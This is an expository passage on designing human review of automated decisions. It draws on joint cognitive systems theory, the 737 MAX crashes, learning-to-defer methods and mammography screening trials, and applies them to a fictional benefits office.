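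Woods's standard for a good joint system was what later researchers call synergy. He predicted that a person filtering a machine's answers was unlikely to meet this standard and might do worse than the machine alone. Almost forty years later, a large meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that this was true on average. The theory can therefore produce correct predictions, but this one concerned the arrangement Woods was criticising, so it provides little evidence about whether his alternative works.

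### Technicians who followed and technicians who steered

For *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program gave the technicians checks to carry out and used the results they reported to work towards a diagnosis. Woods and colleagues explain that its designers had assumed it could solve the problem alone if it received the right data.

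That assumption often failed. Some instructions were vague, and technicians sometimes carried them out wrongly. The equipment could be in a condition the designers had not foreseen, or the program could contain a mistake. The program then based its questions on a false picture of the equipment and could not detect this on its own.

Passive technicians treated the job as collecting data. They followed the program's instructions and tended to keep following them when the program went wrong. Active technicians formed their own idea of the fault and of what the program's questions were meant to establish. They could fill in what a vague instruction left out, notice when a question no longer made sense, and redirect the program when it went wrong. The active technicians did better because they used knowledge of the equipment that the program's designers had not expected them to need.

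Both groups of technicians were in the loop, since the program could do nothing without them. The important difference was whether they were thinking about the fault. But the technicians settled into these styles on their own, so the active ones may have known more about the equipment. In that case, telling the others to be more active would not have helped much.

Training can also make people passive. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) report that passive monitoring is common when operators have learned to give a fixed response to each signal. An office that trains its caseworkers to click through a checklist could be teaching them the same passivity.

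This study helps answer the common objection that a theory from cockpits and control rooms doesn't apply to decisions about people. The settings do differ. A control-room crew manages one continuous process and soon sees the effects of its actions, while a caseworker judges one file after another. Pilots and passengers both want to land safely, but an office that wants to save money may have different interests from its claimants.

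Woods (1994), in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, replies that researchers can find general truths about thinking only by studying it in particular settings. He quotes Hutchins, who held that the patterns Hutchins found concern human activity in general, though nobody could discover them without knowing the details of a domain. That hope is reasonable, but a pattern found in cockpits still needs to be checked in offices. The technicians' work is a stronger reply because they diagnosed one fault at a time with help from a program, which is much closer to handling claims than to flying a plane.

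A technician who replaces the wrong part usually finds out because the equipment still doesn't work, but a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake. Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as one that adapts, and an office can't adapt to mistakes it never learns of. Their theory explains why such an office would perform badly, but most of their evidence comes from places where people did learn of their mistakes.

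### Who does what better

A simpler way to design a joint system is to give each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts led a report on air navigation and traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. It listed people as better at improvising and using judgment, for example, and machines as better at fast, repetitive work. *The ironies of human factors* explains that such comparisons became known as MABA-MABA lists, from "men are better at, machines are better at".

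Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that no improvement to these lists will make people and machines work well together. The lists depend on the **substitution myth**, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. Automation does change the work. People have to adapt their skills and routines, and somebody has to set the machine up, supervise it and work out what it is doing. People also have questions that nobody had to ask when a person did the task by hand. Woods reports that the most common questions about automation include "what is it doing?" and "what will it do next?"

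In the benefits office, a list would probably assign payslips to the software, which reads quickly and never tires, and unusual claims to the caseworkers, who have better judgment. But caseworkers may recognise an unusual claim partly because they have read thousands of ordinary payslips. If the office follows the list and they stop reading payslips, their judgment may decline, making the list inaccurate. Bainbridge feared a similar decline in operators who no longer ran a plant by hand.

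Fitts was more careful than this criticism may suggest. According to IFATCA, he valued human flexibility and wanted people in the air traffic system to have active rather than passive tasks.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that relative strengths still matter. The paper accepts many of Dekker and Woods's criticisms but distinguishes an actor's fixed abilities from what that actor can do in a given situation. Software may read payslips better in general, but a caseworker who has just phoned the employer about a payslip understands that one better. The paper therefore recommends that people and machines share some tasks and pass others back and forth as circumstances change. That seems sensible for an emergency team, but in an office that makes legal decisions, it could leave a claimant unsure who had decided the claim.

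Dekker and others dismissed some of the field's standard concepts, such as trust in automation, as folk psychology. Researchers who use these concepts replied that experimenters have measured them in many studies. They also objected to Dekker and Woods's use of the word "abracadabra", which they considered a caricature of their own framework for deciding how much to automate.

A fixed division of work can also do better than ordinary advice, as Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree did in a simulation. But the simulation didn't change anyone's job. Dekker and Woods would expect problems to appear after months of real use, which neither side has tested.

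### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what can happen when a manufacturer tests people's response to a fault separately from the fault's other effects. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward on the wing, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that crashed, the sensor wrongly indicated that the angle was dangerously steep, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Before the first crash, Boeing had not described MCAS in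 the pilots' manual.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed pilots would notice the tail moving, counter it with their normal controls and, if necessary, cut the power to the motor that moved it. Pilots already knew the long-standing procedure for a runaway tail motor.

Boeing also tested this in a simulator, as the NTSB explained in a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the design. Test pilots experienced the unwanted tail movement and dealt with it. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A false reading from that sensor has other effects:

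| | Simulator test | Lion Air and Ethiopian flights |
|---|---|---|
| Tail movement | MCAS moved the tail when it should not have | MCAS moved the tail repeatedly |
| Stall warning | None | The control column shook, wrongly warning of a stall |
| Instruments | No conflict between the two sides | The two pilots' instruments disagreed |
| What the pilots had to work out | How to stop the tail moving | Which of several problems was real, and which to deal with first |

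The NTSB found that the pilots in the accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers consider how the alarms from a failure, taken together, affect pilots' ability to recognise the problem and respond.

The MCAS case fits the theory closely. MCAS did what its designers had specified for the reading it received, and test pilots could handle the tail movement when they had nothing else to deal with. The two still failed together because the fault that triggered MCAS also made the pilots' task harder. Software and caseworkers in the benefits office could fail in the same way. A misread payslip might produce both a wrong refusal and a summary that makes the refusal look well founded. A test that showed caseworkers wrong refusals beside accurate summaries would therefore overestimate how many they catch.

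The case gives the theory only limited support. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane, cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. So pilots could sometimes recover as Boeing expected, although that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit. A simple change to one component would also have helped. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree, and an engineer could see the danger of relying on one sensor without a theory of joint cognitive systems. The theory adds a reason to distrust the simulator result, which seemed to show that one sensor was acceptable because the pilots would cope.

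### Who answers for the whole

If a failure arises from how the parts of a system fit together, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. After a plane crash, the maker can blame the airline's training, the airline can blame the manual, and everyone can blame the regulator that approved the plane. After the 737 MAX crashes, American prosecutors charged one individual, a former Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In a parable by Woods and colleagues, the designers protest that they followed the commandments of their profession.

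IFATCA replies that people build technology as well as use it, so all failures are human failures and responsibility must be divided among the humans. Designers and managers may then also have to answer for a failure, whereas a component-level inquiry might stop at the pilot. This leaves open how to divide the responsibility among them.

Explaining a failure is also different from judging people for it. An engineer can explain how several weaknesses combined to bring down a bridge, and a court can still hold one person responsible for signing a calculation they knew was wrong. The theory also includes a rule about responsibility, which Woods and colleagues take from the aviation researcher Charles Billings: people who remain responsible for safe operation must keep effective authority over it.

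The hardest case is one where everyone did an adequate job and the system still failed. The theory predicts such cases but gives little guidance on who should then answer to the people harmed. An organisation can prepare by making someone responsible for how the parts work together and giving that person the authority to change them.

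## Deciding which cases go to a person

One thing that person could change is which cases a reviewer sees. If the fictional benefits office has 500 staff hours and reviews all 10,000 claims, each claim gets three minutes. The office could use the hours in other ways:

- **Review uncertain claims.** The software decides most claims and passes the doubtful ones to a caseworker, an arrangement known as **deferral**.
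- **Review a random sample.** Caseworkers check some claims thoroughly, whatever the software's output.
- **Judge separately.** The office uses Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree, in which a second caseworker settles disagreements between the first and the software.
- **Split the task.** The software does some of the work on every claim and a caseworker does the rest.

Having caseworkers review every file has a legal advantage. Under the ICO's draft guidance, if no caseworker had reviewed a claimant's file, the office would owe that claimant the safeguards for full automation.

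### Levels and types of automation

Engineers have often described the division of work on a single scale. The best-known version, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four types of automation, one for each stage of a task:

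1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. choosing what to do
4. doing it.

A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage. One benefits office might let software collect payslips, compare them with the declared income and send letters, but leave the decision to a caseworker. Another might have caseworkers type in the payslips and let software decide. Both offices might be rated near the middle of a single automation scale, although caseworkers exercise judgment in the first and only enter data in the second.

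Automation can increase human control, though a single scale suggests that it reduces it. For example, software that finds every document relevant to a claim automates a lot of work but gives the caseworker more control over the decision. A single number also can't show that an office may automate ordinary claims fully and unusual ones hardly at all.

Like Dekker and Woods, Parasuraman and colleagues recognise that automation changes people's work, and even four separate levels of automation don't describe that change. Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, give an example from road maintenance. If an AI system schedules the repairs, highway engineers may need a new role confirming its schedule, which may require more coordination with everyone else.

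### The deferral rule

To decide whether a particular case should go to a person, an organisation can compare expected losses. An expected loss is the chance of each mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. The organisation should pass a case to a person when:

person's expected loss + cost of review < machine's expected loss

Suppose the benefits office counts each wrong decision as a loss of 1 and would spend five staff hours to prevent one. A half-hour review then costs 0.1. The software has a 30% chance of being wrong about a claim with conflicting income records. Caseworkers with half an hour catch 80% of wrong outputs and overturn 5% of right ones, so the chance of a wrong decision after review is:

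0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.095

Adding the cost of review gives 0.195, which is less than 0.30, so the claim should go to a caseworker. For an ordinary claim with a 3% chance of error, review would raise that chance to about 5.5%, so the office should not send the claim for review, even if caseworkers' time were free.

At these rates, review is worthwhile when the software has more than about an 18% chance of being wrong. If the office considers a wrong refusal three times as bad as a wrong payment, the threshold for reviewing refusals falls to about 6%. An office with a fixed number of hours can instead rank claims by how much loss a review would prevent, then work down the list until time runs out.

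### Why the software needs data on human errors

The simplest way to choose cases is to send people those on which the software has low confidence. This method ignores how likely a person is to get the same case wrong. Suppose the software has a 30% chance of being wrong about a self-employed claimant's accounts, but caseworkers find such accounts confusing and have a 28% chance of being wrong. On another claim, the software has a 20% chance of being wrong and a caseworker 5%. An office using this method would review the first claim before the second, even though review would reduce the chance of error by 2 percentage points on the first and 15 on the second.

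**Learning-to-defer** methods estimate how well the model and the person would each do on a case. They train on past cases for which the organisation knows the right answer and what a person decided. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a method in which the model can answer "defer" as well as, for example, "approve" or "refuse". Training rewards the model for giving the right answer, and also for deferring on cases that the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the choice that minimises expected loss.

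Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on images from 100 categories. The classifier alone classified about 79% of the images correctly. Their simulated expert was right 94% of the time on some categories and guessed at random on the others. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, the method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one based on confidence scores. Outside that range, the two were about equally accurate.

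An earlier method failed in this setup because it learned never to defer to the expert. As training went on, the classifier made almost no errors on its training images, while the expert's error rate stayed the same, so deferring seemed to offer no benefit. An office could make the same mistake by judging its software on the claims the supplier used to train it.

A simulated expert has fixed strengths, but real caseworkers get tired, learn and differ from one another. To measure their errors, the office would need to have them decide some claims without seeing the software's output, and would then have to establish the right answers. It would have to keep doing this after deferral began, because otherwise it would only see how caseworkers handle the claims deferred to them.

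Newer methods can choose both which expert decides a case and what information that expert receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes these choices while taking into account what each costs. In the benefits office, such a system might determine when it is worth paying for an employer's records before a caseworker opens the file. That brings deferral closer to the system-level conception, because the reviewer's information becomes part of the design.

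### The same 500 hours, spent differently

Suppose the office uses its 500 hours to give 1,000 flagged claims half an hour each, and these claims contain 300 of the 500 errors. Caseworkers correct 80% of these errors, or 240, and wrongly overturn 5% of the other 700 claims, or 35. That leaves 500 − 240 + 35 = 295 errors. The table compares this with other uses of the same hours. The first row uses the earlier example's 40% catch rate and 3% false-override rate.

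| Claims reviewed | Time per claim | Errors among them | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 3 minutes | 500 | 585 |
| Random 1,000 | 30 minutes | 50 | about 508 |
| Flagged 1,000, good flags | 30 minutes | 300 | 295 |
| Flagged 1,000, poor flags | 30 minutes | 100 | 465 |

The caseworkers are equally good in the last three rows, so the differences come entirely from which claims they see. Flagging helps only if the 1,000 claims contain at least 59 errors.

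Deferral works poorly when the software is confident but wrong. If it misreads a payslip and produces a plausible figure, it may not flag the claim. In the last row, 400 of the 500 errors are in claims that no caseworker opens. The caseworkers' own work would not reveal this, since they would still be correcting most of the errors in the claims they were given.

A random sample of unflagged claims can reveal whether the flags are good or poor, even though checking it barely changes the number of errors. About 2.2% of unflagged claims are wrong with good flags, and about 4.4% with poor flags. A sample of 100 would therefore contain about two or four errors, a difference too small to tell good flags from poor ones. A sample of 500 would contain about 11 or 22. Checking that many would take half of the office's hours, but the office could spread the work over several months. Caseworkers would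 also wrongly overturn about 24 correct decisions in such a sample, so somebody would have to recheck the overturned claims before relying on the count.

The office would need to keep sampling, because flags that work well at first can get worse. When researchers tried Google's mammography AI on current cases at 12 British screening sites, the data differed enough from the older data that the system's threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

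### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is the best test so far of selective review in a redesigned workflow. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) and recall women with suspicious images for further tests. They find nothing suspicious in most of the mammograms they read.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this standard double reading or to a new procedure. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the new procedure worked:

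1. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score, but first read the images without the software's marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then looked again with marks on the suspicious areas.
4. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms.
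5. They could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and a person always made the final decision.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to be slower to recall a woman with a low score and quicker to recall one with a high score. In signal detection terms, the radiologist's threshold would move with the chance of cancer, as it should.

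*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

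| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found by screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The new procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

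Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

In an interim analysis of 39,996 women screened with AI, the 7% with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that screening detected. Only six of the 244 detected cancers were among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. But these figures leave out cancers that screening missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a model that also gives scores up to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval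 cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore not have had a second reader with either version.

These were not all confident mistakes, because some of the cancers may have been invisible when the women were screened. In retrospective studies cited by Lång and colleagues, only about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

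MASAI is strong evidence that an organisation can redesign a whole workflow and get better results with less work. The researchers tested people, software and rules together and measured what happened to patients, as the system-level conception recommends. But they compared the new workflow with ordinary double reading without AI, and no group of women had double reading with AI added. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the redesign and how much from good software. It also can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the experience rule.

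The MASAI trial took place at a single reading centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A person still read every mammogram, so the trial tested where to use a second reader, not whether software can safely decide some cases alone.

### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM tested a different arrangement in Germany's screening programme. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI viewer. The viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software rated as highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

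In this safety net, the machine checks the person's decision, which reverses the usual roles. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that were tagged normal, although they spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these, compared with 67 on the rest.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar recall rate. Much of this difference comes from the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The researchers did not assign women to groups at random. Some radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. For part of the study, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and annotations did not transfer well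 between the two programs. Harder cases were therefore more likely to end up in the group without AI.

A missing zoom function had changed which patients got the new form of review. This illustrates the system-level argument, because a test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. It also makes PRAIM weaker evidence than MASAI that the new arrangement works. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, warn more generally that the larger and more precise gains in detection come from studies without randomisation, as one would expect if other differences between the groups were responsible.

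Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less reading, and detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. This scenario is the closest the study comes to true deferral, but nobody ran the programme this way. Figures on interval cancers were not yet available, so the study can't show how many cancers were missed in the mammograms tagged as normal.

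England has begun a larger trial of AI in breast screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### When person and machine judge separately

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) also tested separate judgments in breast screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, they replaced the second human reader with AI on past mammograms from two London centres. Pairs of human readers then settled disagreements, a step called arbitration. At one centre, the pairs also reviewed cases where both readers had recommended a recall.

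The results were about as accurate as those of two human readers, with half as many initial readings. But the number of arbitrations rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, this saves about 40% of the time.

Arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. The first reader or the AI had recommended recalling 44 of the 136 women who later had interval cancers, but only 12 of these recalls remained after arbitration. The arbitrators had some reason to doubt the AI. They overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check, the AI had marked the wrong place. Arbitration also raised the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. An organisation that collects separate judgments therefore has to design how people settle disagreements,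 including what evidence they see.

The cost of review may matter as much as its accuracy. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, which modelled British breast screening, found that adding AI to two human readers gave the largest health gain per woman but was not worth the cost. Replacing both readers with AI was very likely the most cost-effective option. That result depends on small differences in accuracy, which could shrink in routine use.

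## Designing the reviewer's information, time and feedback

Once the fictional benefits office has decided which claims go to a caseworker, it has to make sure the caseworker can judge them well. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
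- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough about the situation, including which action would help.
- **Self-control.** The reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to reduce the risk.

In the benefits office, they might look like this:

| Condition | What the office must supply | How its absence would show |
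|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An override that takes effect before the letter goes out | Managers reverse overrides, or nobody makes any |
| Epistemic access | The claimant's documents and the software's known weaknesses | Caseworkers overturn right and wrong decisions equally often |
| Self-control | Varied work and manageable shifts | Caseworkers miss more errors late in the day |
| Fitting intentions | Targets that reward accuracy as well as speed | Caseworkers notice errors but approve them anyway |

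On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and is also effective if they have fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the setting. The conditions come from a conceptual argument, so they are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting how many errors a reviewer will catch.

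Two cases in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) show why the diagnosis matters, because a course on automation bias would have fixed neither. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this, so the advisers lacked causal power. Sterz and colleagues would call such an override a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had the power to check automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients but lacked fitting intentions. Managers wanted volume, and many staff processed the notices without proper review.

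### Judging before seeing the verdict

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's answer is meant to stop the answer from shaping that judgment. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this on people reading X-rays. Those who saw the AI's findings alongside the image were at higher risk of anchoring on them than those who first made a provisional diagnosis. But the people who saw the findings with the image also felt that the AI made them faster and more confident, and they rated it as more useful.

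Other results are mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes research in which judging first reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but also made experts less likely to use advice from an AI more accurate than they were. One study it cites found no significant difference in accuracy. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, physicians who judged first did worse once the AI began to fail. Judging first seems to change how much people rely on the AI more consistently than it improves their ability to tell good advice from bad.

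Software saves caseworkers little time if they have to record their own decision on every claim before seeing its answer. But the recorded decisions are useful even if they don't improve the final ones. They show how often the software changed a caseworker's mind and, where the office later learns the right answer, whether the change was for the better. For work that isn't urgent, the EDPS suggests collecting them to detect automation bias.

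### Making people stop and think

Judging first is an example of **cognitive forcing**, which means interrupting quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" serves the same purpose. Designers also call such obstacles **friction**.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "forcing" designs, which made people decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was unsure.

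| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. It did not significantly change overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that participants did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. A drop that small could be chance, but it suggests that forcing replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

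The three forcing versions did about equally well, so a 30-second delay may achieve as much as requiring a full independent judgment. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An office that lets caseworkers choose the screen they like best could therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through. Forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others.

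The experiment took about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people get used to the interruptions. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, warn that badly designed friction causes frustration and that people can learn to ignore it. They note that researchers have mostly tested friction on one person using one AI system. A delay that helps a caseworker might only create a queue when four departments handle the same claim. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

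### Evidence in place of a verdict

Software can also withhold its recommendation altogether and help the person weigh the options. Researchers call this **evaluative AI**. In the benefits office, the screen might list the payslips that support the declared income and those that conflict with it, leaving the conclusion to the caseworker.

This differs from explaining a recommendation, which gives reasons for an answer the software has already chosen. Explanations make little difference on average and can do harm. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation.

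La Rosa and Beretta describe two intermediate designs. In one, the software argues for opposite answers, and in the other, it shows the most similar past cases for each option. Sterz and colleagues describe a third, based on a statistical method called conformal prediction, in which the software offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. This could help a doctor choosing among 40 diagnoses, but a benefits caseworker would learn only that either approval or refusal might be right.

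Presenting evidence instead of a recommendation leaves more work to the caseworker. The caseworker also needs the original documents, because the software still selects the evidence. There is much less research on this approach than on recommendations.

### Time to look and permission to disagree

A better screen helps little if the reviewer has only twenty seconds per claim. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, suggests setting a maximum workload for each shift, keeping reviewers free of other tasks while they review, and requiring breaks after distressing or high-stakes decisions.

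A maximum workload also forces managers to decide openly how to handle a rise in claims. If claims double in an office without a limit, caseworkers have half as long for each one, although nobody decided that this was acceptable. With a limit, a backlog forms, and a manager has to hire staff, review fewer claims or tell claimants to wait. The main evidence for such limits is what happened without them, as in Poland, where advisers had excessive workloads, but this doesn't show how many errors a particular limit would prevent.

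Reviewers also need to be able to disagree safely. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate to override a system that could later prove right. Making them justify their decisions can encourage care, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may let errors through to avoid filing one. The benefits office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of approvals and overrides, so that neither choice is easier.

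Lack of authority may affect how overseers feel as well as what they decide. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one.

Protecting caseworkers who override the system also protects those who do so out of prejudice. The office can limit this problem by studying patterns across many overrides, while promising not to punish anyone for a single honest mistake.

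### Feedback and planted errors

In the pooled experiments, feedback seemed to help most when the AI explained its output. Caseworkers get some feedback from appeals, but it arrives late and covers only contested refusals. Hardly anyone appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. The office could have a senior colleague recheck a random sample of claims and report back within days, although this takes up its best staff's time.

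Many airports use another solution, called **threat image projection**, in which software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who spot the object learn immediately that it was a test. In the American system it describes, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. The paper's own experiments found that similar tests can help people notice rare targets.

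Planted errors could also help an inspector tell a careful reviewer from a rubber-stamper, which is hard to do from a few random files. If the office plants 20 errors, a rubber-stamper will catch none, while a caseworker who typically catches 40% of errors has less than one chance in 20,000 of missing them all. Smaller differences take longer to measure. If caseworkers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 28% to 54%.

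In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos by changing some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos themselves before seeing the AI's scores. They disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors in the analysis and with 10% of the scores that were roughly right. Overruling every score they disagreed with would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

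The raters set their own scores first and rarely changed them, revising 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a good AI score. Judging first protected them fairly well from the AI's mistakes, including ones they hadn't noticed, but they also ignored much of its good advice.

Raters caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, so a manager could raise the office's catch rate just by planting more obvious errors. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on software that turns questions into database queries. The checks held back at least 70% of every kind of planted error, but only 44% of the software's own wrong answers. People may differ from automated checks, but an office should treat its catch rate on planted errors as an optimistic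 estimate.

Planting errors can also change how people review. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners miss rare threats partly because they become less inclined to report one. Seeing threats more often may make them more willing to raise the alarm without making them better at recognising a gun. A false alarm at an airport takes a few minutes to resolve, but in the benefits office it could turn a right decision into a wrong one. The office should therefore include correct decisions in the test and count how many the caseworkers overturn. It also has to remove the planted errors before any letters go out.

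### What reviewing is like as a job

Experiments lasting an hour or less reveal little about how people cope with reviewing as a regular job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience of marking. Each group had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

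Most participants began by re-marking everything, then realised that they couldn't finish and that the AI wasn't saving them any work. They felt frustrated, useless or bored. Some then focused on answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to be weaker, or on students who had narrowly failed. One participant looked for students the AI had failed by mistake and found this more satisfying than taking away marks.

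Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and talk to other reviewers. When they designed their own screens, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, so that nobody would feel obliged to re-mark every test. Leaving it out may be sensible but would conflict with the ICO's draft guidance, which expects a person to review each decision. The researchers turned the results into 12 points for designers to consider. They did not measure whether the new screens would help reviewers catch more errors.

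In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and commented on its behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

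The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. In week 9 the researchers made six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments.

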